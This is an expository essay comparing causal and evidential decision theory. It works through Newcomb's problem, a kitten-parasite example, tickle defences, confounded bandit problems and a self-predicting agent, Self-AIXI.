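|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −4 | −7 |
| Leave the kitten alone | −5 | −2 |
| Take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 |

In the three-node graph, an arrow runs from the contents of the box to the choice, although the money doesn't cause the choice. A more realistic graph would add a node for the agent's character, which affects both the choice and the prediction. Setting the action would cut the arrow from character to choice, and the values would stay the same.

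An agent that sets the action takes both boxes whatever it believes about the opaque one. If the probability that the opaque box is full is p, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. For an agent that conditions on the action, taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's error rate is below 49.95%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

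Everitt and colleagues conclude that problems with this structure may be fairly common, because people often predict each other somewhat better than chance. They mention spouses judging whether their partners will be faithful and employers judging whether their employees are trustworthy. Predictions about a computer program could be much more accurate, since the predictor might be able to read the program's source code.

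### From Savage to the causal theories

Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the standard account before this dispute, does not determine which probabilities to use as weights. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent has a function that takes an action a and returns probabilities Pₐ for the percepts. Pₐ can be either P(e | do(a)) or P(e | a), and Savage's formula works equally well with either. The philosopher John Pollock likewise notes that the classical formula does not specify which type of probability it contains.

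The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The value of studying depends on the probability of passing *if* the student studies, and a decision theory has to interpret that "if".

Savage assigned probabilities to states of the world and used the same ones for every act. The result then depends on how one describes the states. If the student's states are "pass" and "fail", with the same probabilities whether or not the student studies, studying is a waste of effort. In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" favour taking both boxes. If the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, taking one box pays 1,000,000 or 0, and taking both pays 1,000 or 1,001,000. The averages are then 990,000 and 11,000, the same values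 that conditioning gives.

Richard Jeffrey dealt with the student's problem by letting the probabilities of the states depend on the act. His theory, which became the standard form of evidential decision theory, uses ordinary conditional probabilities such as P(pass | study). Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, presents this change as an improvement on Savage's theory. Under Jeffrey's theory, the student should study, but the agent should not pet the kitten.

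Causal decision theorists wanted to keep the advice about studying without the advice about the kitten. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares the formulas they proposed. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted each outcome by the probability of a conditional sentence, "if I were to do a, this outcome would result". David Lewis instead averaged over what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of these, written K, specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The value of an act A is then

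U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(A and K)

where V is the value that Jeffrey's theory would give to doing A if K were true. The weights P(K) are the same for every act. Brian Skyrms used the same formula but described K as the facts that affect the outcome and that the agent cannot influence. This is the version that Everitt and colleagues adopt, with the hidden state s as K.

James Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel used a method called imaging to suppose an action. Conditioning on petting the kitten drops the 500 agents who leave it alone and averages over the rest. Imaging keeps the total at 1,000 by replacing each of those 500 with an agent that differs only in the petting and its consequences, so whether it has the parasite stays the same.

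The formulas differ in how much they assume about what would happen. Gallow gives the example of a $1 bet on a coin toss that costs $100 to enter. A person who took it would lose either $99 or $100, but before the toss there may be no fact about which amount. If so, the conditionals "if I bet, I would lose $99" and "if I bet, I would lose $100" are both false. The formula of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper then gives each a probability of zero, so the bet gets a value of zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis avoided this by requiring only that each act would lead to definite chances. An environment model also requires only definite chances, since P(e | s, a) can be any number between 0 and 1. Joyce and Sobel allowed even the chances to be indefinite.

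In *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis suggested that the various causal theories are more alike than they seem. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls thinking that this understated their differences, and Vassend notes that Pearl also doubts that all the versions are equivalent. Gallow proves that the theories give the same values under assumptions such as that each act would have a definite outcome and that the agent has no information from the future. The examples of the kitten and the boxes satisfy these assumptions, so the choice of theory doesn't affect the values in the table.

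### In what sense the supposition is counterfactual

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, call any sentence of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen" a counterfactual. When the agent is choosing, it may still do a, although the word "counterfactual" suggests that it does not. An agent that simulates four actions considers four counterfactuals, and then makes the "if" part of one of them true by acting.

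Such sentences are ambiguous. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes could say, "If I took only one box, I would be rich, because the predictor would have seen it coming." Philosophers call this backtracking, because it reasons from the act back to a different past. With backtracking counterfactuals, Gibbard and Harper's formula would recommend taking one box. They need the other reading, in which the past stays fixed and only the act and its effects change. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that the problem is fundamental. In his view, anyone attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears, or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of counterfactuals.

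Stern uses an example from American football to explain the point of holding the past fixed. Pete Carroll, the coach of the Seattle Seahawks, called a pass in the last moments of the 2015 Super Bowl, and his team lost. Afterwards he might wonder what would have happened if he had called a run. To make a better call next time, he needs to know what a run would have led to in the same situation. It wouldn't help him coach to know what would have had to be different earlier in the game for him to call a run.

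Lewis tried to capture this reading by ranking possible worlds according to their similarity to the actual one. In his ranking, the most similar worlds avoid large violations of the laws of nature and match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. So in the most similar world where Carroll calls a run, almost everything before the call is the same as in the actual world. In the most similar world where the agent takes one box, the opaque box has the same contents as in the actual world.

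The do-operator gives the same result more directly, by cutting the arrows into the act. Lewis hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, whereas people who use causal graphs take the causal relations as given and derive the counterfactuals from them. The philosopher Rachael Briggs showed in 2012 that the two approaches also differ in their logic, but her result concerns conditionals nested inside other conditionals, which don't arise in the kitten and boxes examples.

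Pearl also uses "counterfactual" in a stricter sense, for questions about a case that one has already observed. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, illustrate it with Alice, who had two job offers, accepted one and now wonders how the other would have turned out. She has since learned a good deal about both companies, and she should use it. The calculation has three steps:

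1. Use everything observed, including the act and its results, to update beliefs about the hidden facts.
2. Set the act to the alternative.
3. Predict the outcome with the updated beliefs.

Suppose an agent has petted the kitten and doesn't yet know whether it is ill. Given that it petted the kitten, the probability of the parasite is 0.8, so its expected reward if it had left the kitten alone is 0.8 × (−10) = −8. Before the choice, setting gave −5 for leaving the kitten alone, and conditioning gave −2. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense uses the act the agent actually took as evidence, not the act it is supposing.

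Buesing and colleagues prove that these answers, averaged over all the agents, match the value from setting the action. Half of the agents pet the kitten and would have received −8 on average if they had left it alone. The other half left it alone and received −2. The average of −8 and −2 is −5, which is also the value from setting the action to leaving the kitten alone.

Counterfactuals about an observed case also require a more detailed model. Alice has to imagine the second company with the same managers and working conditions it really had. She can't work out how things would have gone in her own case from a model that gives only the probability of a good outcome at each company. Buesing and colleagues therefore write each outcome as a fixed function of the action and separate random factors, which stay the same when the action changes.

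An agent that is still choosing hasn't yet acted or seen a result in the present step, so it doesn't need this machinery. Setting each action and simulating is counterfactual only in Gibbard and Harper's sense. But Halpern and colleagues call the model that results from any intervention "counterfactual", whether or not anyone has observed the case.

### The case for setting

The best-known argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes is that doing so pays more in every state:

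1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and the choice cannot change which.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If it is empty, taking both boxes also pays $1,000 more.
4. If one option pays more in every state, and the choice cannot change the state, one should take that option.

Evidential decision theorists can accept everything except the rule in step 4. They agree with causal theorists that a rule of this kind, known as dominance, needs some restriction. Without one, the student should never study, because not studying saves effort whether the student passes or fails. Causal theorists apply the rule when the act has no influence on the state, while evidential theorists apply it only when the act is not evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem the act is very strong evidence about the state, so evidential theorists don't apply the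 rule there. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think influence is what counts.

Everitt and colleagues give another argument for using P(s) as the weights, which is that an action under my direct control should not change my beliefs about things it does not affect. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an agent that has just petted the kitten and knows the statistics ought to think that it probably has the parasite. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, describes a more careful version as the orthodox view: an act can provide information about things outside the agent's control, but the agent should ignore that information when deciding what to do.

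The agent should ignore this evidence because a choice should improve its situation, not just its opinion of that situation. Leaving the kitten alone lowers the agent's probability that it has the parasite, but does not remove the parasite. Causal theorists call choosing an action to improve one's opinion in this way "managing the news".

An evidential theorist can reply that an action is a fact like any other. If the action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is evidence about the hidden state. The agent will accept that evidence as soon as it has acted, so it seems odd to ignore it a moment earlier. In the kitten example, many would instead reply that an agent who notices its own attraction to cats learns nothing more from petting one. They agree that the agent should pet the kitten, and defend conditioning by disputing the value of −7.

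Vassend offers an argument that doesn't depend on strange correlations. Suppose a computer works well most of the time, and its owner knows nothing about repairing computers. It seems obvious that leaving it alone won't affect how well it works, that tinkering will make it worse, and that the owner should therefore leave it alone. Vassend argues that conditional probabilities can't represent this reasoning. Say the computer will work with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.5 if the owner tinkers, and the chance of tinkering is 20%. The overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Conditioning on leaving it alone raises this to 0.9, so on the evidential view doing nothing is evidence that the computer will work. In a causal graph, doing nothing leaves the graph unchanged.

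Conditioning still gives the right advice here, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend answers that people often lack precise probabilities and have to rely on this kind of reasoning, so a decision theory should be able to represent it. That is a reason to prefer causal models as an account of how people reason about acts, but it doesn't show that an agent with well-defined probabilities would choose badly by conditioning.

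### The case for conditioning

The main argument on the other side is that agents who condition end up richer:

1. Those who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and those who take both leave with $11,000.
2. Everyone involved wants only money, and everyone knows these averages in advance.
3. If people who choose in one way predictably get more of what everyone wants, that is the better way to choose.

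Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to causal decision theory. Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes Arif Ahmed's version, in which one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

Causal theorists accept the averages but reject the inference from them. Nearly everyone who took one box had a million dollars in front of them, while almost no one who took both did. Among agents with a full box, those who take both leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. Ben Plommer, in a comment on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the predictor has already rewarded one-boxers for being the kind of agent they are, so they would lose nothing by unexpectedly taking both boxes. If an agent that sets the action is sure that it will take both boxes, it gives the full box a probability of only 0.01. It therefore expects to be poor, but its values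 are 10,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so it sees no way to gain by taking only one.

Everitt and colleagues are not persuaded by this. They hold that the right decision is the one that gets the most utility, and that in Newcomb's problem the agents who get the most take one box. But they also think that petting the kitten gets the most utility, although agents who pet it have a lower average (−7) than those who don't (−2). One way to make sense of both verdicts is to compare what would happen if every agent followed the same rule. If every agent petted the kitten, the average would be −4, and if none did, it would be −5, because the parasite doesn't respond to how agents decide. The predictor does, so if every agent took one box and the predictor stayed as accurate as before, the average would be $990,000.

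On this test, setting fails with the boxes and conditioning fails with the kitten, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. The test can also favor taking one box when conditioning does not. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* discusses an essay by Preston Greene, who proposes to judge decision theories by how successful they are. Applied to an agent's dispositions, this recommends taking one box even when both are transparent and the agent can see the $1,000 it leaves behind. An agent that conditions would take both, because once it has seen the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the box contains. So the fact that one-boxers are richer is at best an argument for being an agent whom the predictor expects to take one box, and conditioning is only one way to be such an agent.

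Philosophers disagree. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest large survey of the profession, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and the rest gave some other answer. These percentages cover the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question. Another 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough. Of the 48 decision theory specialists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one.

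## When the two calculations agree

Setting an action and conditioning on it lead to different choices about the kitten and the boxes only because they weight the hidden states differently. If the weights are the same, the two calculations must agree.

### The condition

An agent that has been running for a while also has a history h, which may already tell it something about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues give versions of the two formulas for this case:

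P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

P(e | h, a) = Σ_s P(s | h, a) · P(e | s, h, a)

By Bayes' rule, the weights in the second formula are

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h) · P(a | s, h) / P(a | h)

The ratio P(a | s, h) / P(a | h) is the probability of the action in state s divided by its overall probability. When the action is petting the kitten and the state is having the parasite, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which raises the probability of the parasite from 0.5 to 0.8.

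Now suppose that, given the history, the action is independent of the hidden state. Then P(a | s, h) = P(a | h) for every s, the ratio is always 1, and

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h)

The two sums are now equal term by term. Each percept has the same probability in both, so each action has the same expected reward. (The proof divides by P(a | h), so it only covers actions to which the agent gives a positive probability.)

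The calculations can also agree without independence. If the parasite did no harm, petting would be worth 1 and not petting 0 on either calculation, however strongly the parasite attracted its hosts to cats. Even when the calculations give different values, they can lead to the same choice, as in the kitten example when the parasite makes petting only slightly more likely.

Agreement is not always a good sign, because a modeller can produce it by leaving out the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that any of their models can be rewritten with only one possible hidden state, without changing the probabilities of the actions and percepts. In the kitten example, the rewritten model would include only the probability of illness given each action, which is 0.8 for agents who pet kittens and 0.2 for agents who don't. Conditioning still gives −7 and −2, but setting now gives the same values,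 because in this model the illness is a chance result of the action. Everitt and colleagues regard it as an open question how to decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

### Choosing from what one knows

The can-collecting robot meets the condition because its program chooses an action using only the history and perhaps a random number. The random number is independent of how many cans are in the next room, so once the history is fixed, the action has the same probability in every hidden state.

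The words "given the history" matter. The robot finds more cans on busy days, and it may search more often after finding several. Someone who saw only its actions could therefore take a search as a sign of a busy day. But the robot can't learn anything from its own decision to search, because it has already taken into account the cans that led to that decision.

For the two calculations to agree, the robot also has to know how it chooses. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes runs one of two programs but doesn't know which. One program takes one box and the other takes both, and a predictor has read the agent's program and filled the boxes accordingly. Each program chooses from the history alone, but to the agent, its choice is evidence about which program it is running, and so about what is in the opaque box. The independence therefore has to hold in the agent's own beliefs. This matters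 little for the robot, because the placement of the cans doesn't depend on its program.

Reinforcement learning texts usually assume an agent like the robot, and they write the probability of the next situation and reward with an ordinary conditioning bar. Under the condition above, a reader can read the bar as either calculation and get the same number.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, turn this into a general argument about online learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. It has three steps:

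1. An agent that learns online has access to the same observations that guided the actions it learns from.
2. It therefore observes everything that influenced those actions, apart from independent chance.
3. Given all the causes of an action, any outcome has the same probability whether one sets the action or conditions on it.

The third step follows from the product formula for causal graphs. Setting the action deletes one factor from the product. If the action's causes are already known, that factor is a constant and cancels in the conditional probability.

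Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a player in a sport like hockey. The player may or may not be healthy, may or may not be close to the goal, and faces a goalie who may or may not be healthy, each with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and such a shot goes in only if the goalie is not healthy. If the player knows that both conditions for shooting hold, both calculations give a scoring probability of 1/2. The calculations differ for a coach who sees that the player is close but doesn't know whether the player is healthy. Conditioning on a shot gives 1/2, because the player shoots only when healthy. Setting the shot gives 1/4, because ordering the player to shoot leaves the probability that the player is healthy at 1/2. An agent that learns from records of other agents' behaviour can, like the coach, lack information that those agents acted on.

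But learning from others doesn't always cause this problem. The Go program AlphaGo was first trained on games between human masters. In Go, both players see the whole board, so the program had access to everything on the board that had guided the masters' moves. Hidden causes that affect only the action are also harmless. If the player's health affected the decision to shoot but not the chance of scoring, the coach would get 1/2 from both calculations.

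Even for an online learner, the agreement doesn't extend to counterfactuals in Pearl's stricter sense, which an agent needs only after it has acted. Suppose the healthy player is close to the goal but passes, and the team scores a moment later. In Schulte and Poupart's model, the goalie must then have been unhealthy, so a shot would certainly have gone in, although before the pass the probability of that was only 1/2.

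The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Schulte and Poupart defend by saying that an agent is transparent to itself. This is plausible for a program, whose inputs are known, but the part that learns must also keep those inputs. If a robot chooses its actions from a full camera image but its environment model receives only a short summary of that image, the model can have the same problem as the coach.

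### An urge the agent can feel

Some philosophers defend evidential decision theory by arguing that the agent in the kitten example is more like the player than the coach. Suppose the parasite influences petting only by producing an urge to pet cats, which the agent can feel. The urge occurs in 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones. An agent that feels the urge should assign probability 0.8 to having the parasite before it decides whether to pet the kitten, and petting the kitten then provides no further evidence of infection.

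Both calculations then give the same values:

- Petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Not petting: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

An agent without the urge has the parasite with probability 0.2, so petting is worth −1 and not petting −2. Either way, petting is better by 1, so an agent that conditions on everything it knows will pet the kitten.

This is the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, named after the slight feeling, or tickle, that tells the agent what it is inclined to do. Its supporters can accept the statistics that made petting look bad. In a group of 1,000 agents, 500 feel the urge. Suppose one in ten of them doesn't pet the kitten, for some unrelated reason, and one in ten of those without the urge pets it anyway:

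| | Number of agents | Infected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, pets | 450 | 360 | −7 |
| Urge, doesn't pet | 50 | 40 | −8 |
| No urge, pets | 50 | 10 | −1 |
| No urge, doesn't pet | 450 | 90 | −2 |

The average reward is −6.4 for the 500 agents who pet the kitten and −2.6 for the 500 who don't. But among agents who feel the same thing, those who pet the kitten do better. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall averages mislead an agent that knows which half of the group it belongs to.

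One objection is that an agent can't feel every influence on its choice. A parasite might draw its hosts to cats without their noticing. An agent that conditions on its action would then have only the overall statistics, and it would leave the kitten alone. Even an agent that felt some of the influence would do the same if, after it had taken account of all its feelings, petting still raised the probability that it had the parasite by more than 0.1.

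A defender can reply that an agent which chooses by comparing expected rewards is not like the agents in the statistics, who act on their urges. If the parasite can't affect the agent's calculation, the agent's choice is not evidence about whether it has the parasite. This reply is strong for an agent that can check its own reasoning, but weaker for one that suspects the parasite of distorting the calculation, for instance by making petting seem more pleasant than it is.

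In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor relies only on an inclination that the agent can feel, and that the opaque box is full for 99% of agents who feel inclined to take one box. An agent with this inclination gives the full box a probability of 0.99 whichever action it then takes. Under conditioning, the expected reward is $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both, so taking both is better, as it is under setting.

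But a better predictor might simulate the agent's whole deliberation, including any last-minute change of mind. Among agents who feel the same inclination, those who take one box would then still be the ones who get the million. The choice would therefore still be evidence about the million even when the agent's earlier feelings are known, and conditioning would recommend taking one box.

The tickle defence therefore makes the two theories agree about the kitten but not about every version of the boxes. That result is ideal for evidential theorists who want to pet the kitten and take one box, but it doesn't show that conditioning always gives the causal theorist's advice.

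### When an inclination is worth knowing

In the kitten example, knowing about the urge changes the values, but petting is the best action under setting in any case. In other problems, an agent can infer from its inclination which action is best.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino that exploits its customers' habits. A bandit problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, such as slot machines. Here there are two machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and half of the time the machines are blinking, independently of each other. Together, these two facts determine which machine a gambler feels like playing, although the gamblers don't know this. The machines can detect drunkenness, and the casino has set the probability of winning accordingly. An asterisk marks the machine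 that the gambler is inclined to play:

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally likely. Setting the choice to M1 gives the average of the first row, (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and setting it to M2 also gives 0.30. Conditioning on the choice of M1 averages only the two situations in which gamblers choose it by inclination, which gives (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, and conditioning on M2 also gives 0.15. In the story, the law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, measure a rate of 30% and find nothing wrong, while ordinary customers win 15% of the time.

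Neither calculation gives a reason to prefer one machine. But suppose a gambler who is about to play M1 stops and treats this inclination as evidence. The situation must then be "sober, not blinking" or "drunk, blinking", where M1 pays 0.15 on average and M2 pays (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. For a gambler inclined to play M2, the figures are reversed. The best policy is therefore to play the machine one is not inclined to play. It wins 45% of the time, compared with 30% for any policy that ignores the inclination.

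This calculation conditions on the intended action and sets the actual one. With x for the intended action, the agent chooses the a that maximises

E[r | x, do(a)] = Σ_s P(s | x) · E[r | s, a]

where E[r | …] is the expected reward. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this the regret decision criterion. The inclination has the same role as the urge in the kitten example. Once it is part of what the agent knows, and the final choice depends only on it and independent chance, the final choice carries no further information. Conditioning on both the inclination and the final choice would then give 0.45 too.

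The equal payouts make the casino look contrived, but the method doesn't depend on them. In a second example, the paper changes the payouts as follows:

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.40* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40* |
| M2 | 0.60 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.60 |

Conditioning now favours M1 (0.40 against 0.15), while setting favours M2 (0.375 against 0.35). A gambler who always played M1 because of the 0.40 would win only 35% of the time. A gambler who goes against their inclination still wins 45% of the time (60% when inclined towards M1 and 30% when inclined towards M2).

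Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tested whether a program could learn this. They used Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each machine with the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. Over 1,000 plays in the first casino, the ordinary version fell about 150 wins short of the best possible policy. A version that kept separate results for each inclination fell short by about 11. A third version also started with records of gamblers who had followed their inclinations, so it mainly had to learn what happened when they didn't, and it fell short by about 1. In the second casino, the three versions fell short by about 84, 13 and 5 wins.

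*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a later and more general treatment, proves that in such problems the best policy that uses the agent's inclination is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because the agent can always disregard its inclination. Using the inclination gives no advantage when no hidden fact affects both the inclination and the reward, as with the can-collecting robot.

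Schulte and Poupart discuss the casino, a counterexample to the idea that agents always know what causes their intentions. They accept that people may be unaware of these causes, but consider this unlikely for a computer program, because its interface defines what can influence its output. That seems right for a program choosing on its own, as long as it keeps its inputs, but the argument doesn't help when a program takes over decisions from people. A doctor's first thought about a treatment may reflect something about the patient that is not in the file, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee warn that a system can perform worse if it discards such human input.

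To use the inclination, the agent must also be free to act against it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that in medicine, overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. It proposes using records of whether patients followed their assigned treatment, which also show something about the hidden differences between patients.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

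Adding the urge or the inclination to what the agent knows makes the two calculations agree. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Meek and Glymour (1994) suggest another way to reconcile them. They argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced, because both sides can follow the same rule of maximising expected reward conditional on what one does. On their account, the two sides disagree about what happens when someone decides.

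If a decision is an intervention, a cause from outside the graph that fixes the action regardless of the parasite, the agent should condition on the intervention. Since the intervention is independent of the parasite, this gives the causal theorist's values, −4 for petting and −5 for not petting. If the decision is instead an ordinary event with ordinary causes, the agent should condition on the petting itself, which gives −7 and −2. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Meek and Glymour don't say whether agents ought to see themselves as intervening.

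Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for this proposal. First, there may be no intervention to condition on. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character fully determines its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs, but only because its evidence about that character is incomplete. Nothing outside the graph affects the choice. But the agent still has to decide, as a robot does even if its program and inputs determine everything it will do.

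Second, an intervention in the technical sense may have nothing to do with the agent's will. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally make it take one box. These fluctuations are independent of the prediction, so they count as interventions. But someone deciding whether to take one box wants to know how good it would be to choose that action, not how good it would be to have a muscle spasm.

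The third problem, which Schwarz develops from an argument of Stern's, arises when the agent is unsure which causal model is right. Suppose it gives two models a probability of 0.5 each. A certain intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. The two are independent within each model, so the agent is certain that the intervention doesn't affect the outcome. Before conditioning on the intervention, the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But the intervention is evidence for the first model and raises that model's probability to 0.9. Conditional on the intervention, the good outcome has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that conditions on interventions would therefore choose this one for the sake of an outcome it can't affect.

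To avoid this, Stern keeps the models' weights fixed while the agent compares actions, as Lewis and Skyrms did with their dependency hypotheses. Schwarz argues that this makes interventions unnecessary. If "parasite" and "no parasite" are two models with fixed weights of 0.5, ordinary conditioning within each model already gives −4 and −5. The procedure for a mixture of environment models has the same structure.

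Information about the future can also make an intervention informative. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* calls such information "exotic evidence". Suppose an infallible messenger tells the agent that its reward will be either −9 or 0. Petting leads to −9 only with the parasite, and not petting leads to 0 only without it. Even if the agent's choice has no causes, petting now implies that it has the parasite, and not petting implies that it doesn't.

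Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, approaches the question from the mathematics and shows that one can write the result of setting an action as an average of conditional probabilities. If u stands for the direct causes of the action, then

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_u P(u) · P(e | u, a)

In the version of the kitten example with an urge, the urge is the only such cause that matters, and half of the agents feel it. The values of petting and not petting are therefore

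- Petting: 0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × (−1) = −4
- Not petting: 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−2) = −5

Setting the action gave these same values in the example without urges. Huber also gives a version in which u stands for all the factors from outside the model. This version requires knowing only which variables come from outside, not how the arrows run. Both versions require the conditional probabilities to be defined, and they may not be if the causes completely determine the action.

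Huber concludes that at least one form of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory. An agent should condition on its total evidence, which often includes both that the action occurs and that the agent is bringing it about.

The formula shows that setting needs no special kind of probability, but it weights the causes by P(u), not P(u | a). In the table of 1,000 agents, 90% of those who pet the kitten feel the urge, as do 10% of those who don't. Using these percentages as weights gives −6.4 for petting and −2.6 for not petting, so an agent that can't feel the urge would again leave the kitten alone. Huber justifies P(u) by assuming that the agent makes the action happen while everything outside the model stays as it is. An evidential theorist can accept the formula but reject P(u) as the weight if they think that the urge, or the facts a predictor relied on, also produced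 the decision.

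## Planning several steps: what the agent assumes about its later actions

When a simulation runs for more than one step, it needs actions for the later steps too, and the value of the first action can depend on what they are. The example with models A and B shows how much. Action x pays 1 under A and 0 under B, action y pays 0.5 under both, and A has a weight of 0.4. Over two steps, expectimax assumes the best action after every simulated reward, which makes x worth 1.1 as a first action and y worth 1.0. Other assumptions give other values:

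- **A fixed sequence.** If the agent has to settle both actions in advance, starting with x is worth at most 0.9 and starting with y is worth 1.0.
- **A fixed policy.** If a coin toss decides the second action, starting with x is worth 0.85 and starting with y is worth 0.95.
- **The agent's own predicted behaviour.** Suppose the agent's self-model, its probabilities for what it will do next, says that with probability q it will draw the right lesson from x, repeating it after a reward of 1 and switching to y after a reward of 0. Suppose also that it expects to stay with y if it starts with y. Starting with x is then worth 0.6 + 0.5q, and starting with y is worth 1.0.

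Self-prediction agrees with expectimax when q = 1. When q is below 0.8, the agent takes y first because it considers itself too unlikely to use what it would learn from x.

### An agent that predicts itself

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its own actions. They wanted to understand programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search ahead for good moves and also train a network to predict the moves that the search picks. While AIXI repeats its whole search after every percept, Self-AIXI searches only one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict its later actions.

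It keeps two mixtures. One is the familiar mixture of environment models, ξ. The other, ζ (zeta), is a mixture of policies, in which a policy gains weight when it gave a high probability to the action the agent actually took. To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI supposes that it takes the action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. If Q(h, a) is the resulting expected return, it takes the action with the highest Q. This is always at least as good as letting ζ choose the present action too, because a maximum is never below an average:

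max_a Q(h, a) ≥ Σ_a ζ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

The agent's real choices are therefore slightly better, by its own estimate, than those its self-model predicted. The self-model learns from these choices and begins to predict better ones, which also improves the agent's next estimates. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

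Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's, but the proof needs two substantial assumptions. One is that the set of policies in ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which is hard to arrange because that policy depends on ζ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a suitable set with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device.

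The other assumption is, roughly, that the agent's shortfall from the best possible return is not much larger after an action it doesn't take than after the one it chooses. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion. In Wyeth's example of how it can fail, an agent wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

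Suppose the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. An expectimax agent assumes it will make the best choice once in the water, so it values jumping at 1. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives swimming a probability of only 0.5, Self-AIXI values jumping at 0.5 and stays. If it did jump, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and drowning 0. But it never jumps, so it never gets the evidence to correct its self-model.

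The choice between setting and conditioning also matters here, because the agent is uncertain about its own policy. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to two policies. One jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, and the other jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. If the agent sets the jump as a hypothesis, the weights stay equal and jumping is worth 0.5. If it conditions on the jump, treating it as evidence about its policy, the swimmer's weight rises to 0.9, jumping is worth 0.9, and the agent jumps. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that one formula in the Self-AIXI paper does not update on the latest action, which would make the agent a causal decision theorist over one step. It takes the version that conditions to be the intended one.

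Even conditioning doesn't guarantee that the agent trusts itself. If it stays on the island once, for whatever reason, the sinker's weight rises to 0.9. When the agent next supposes that it jumps, this only brings the two policies back to equal weights, so it stays again.

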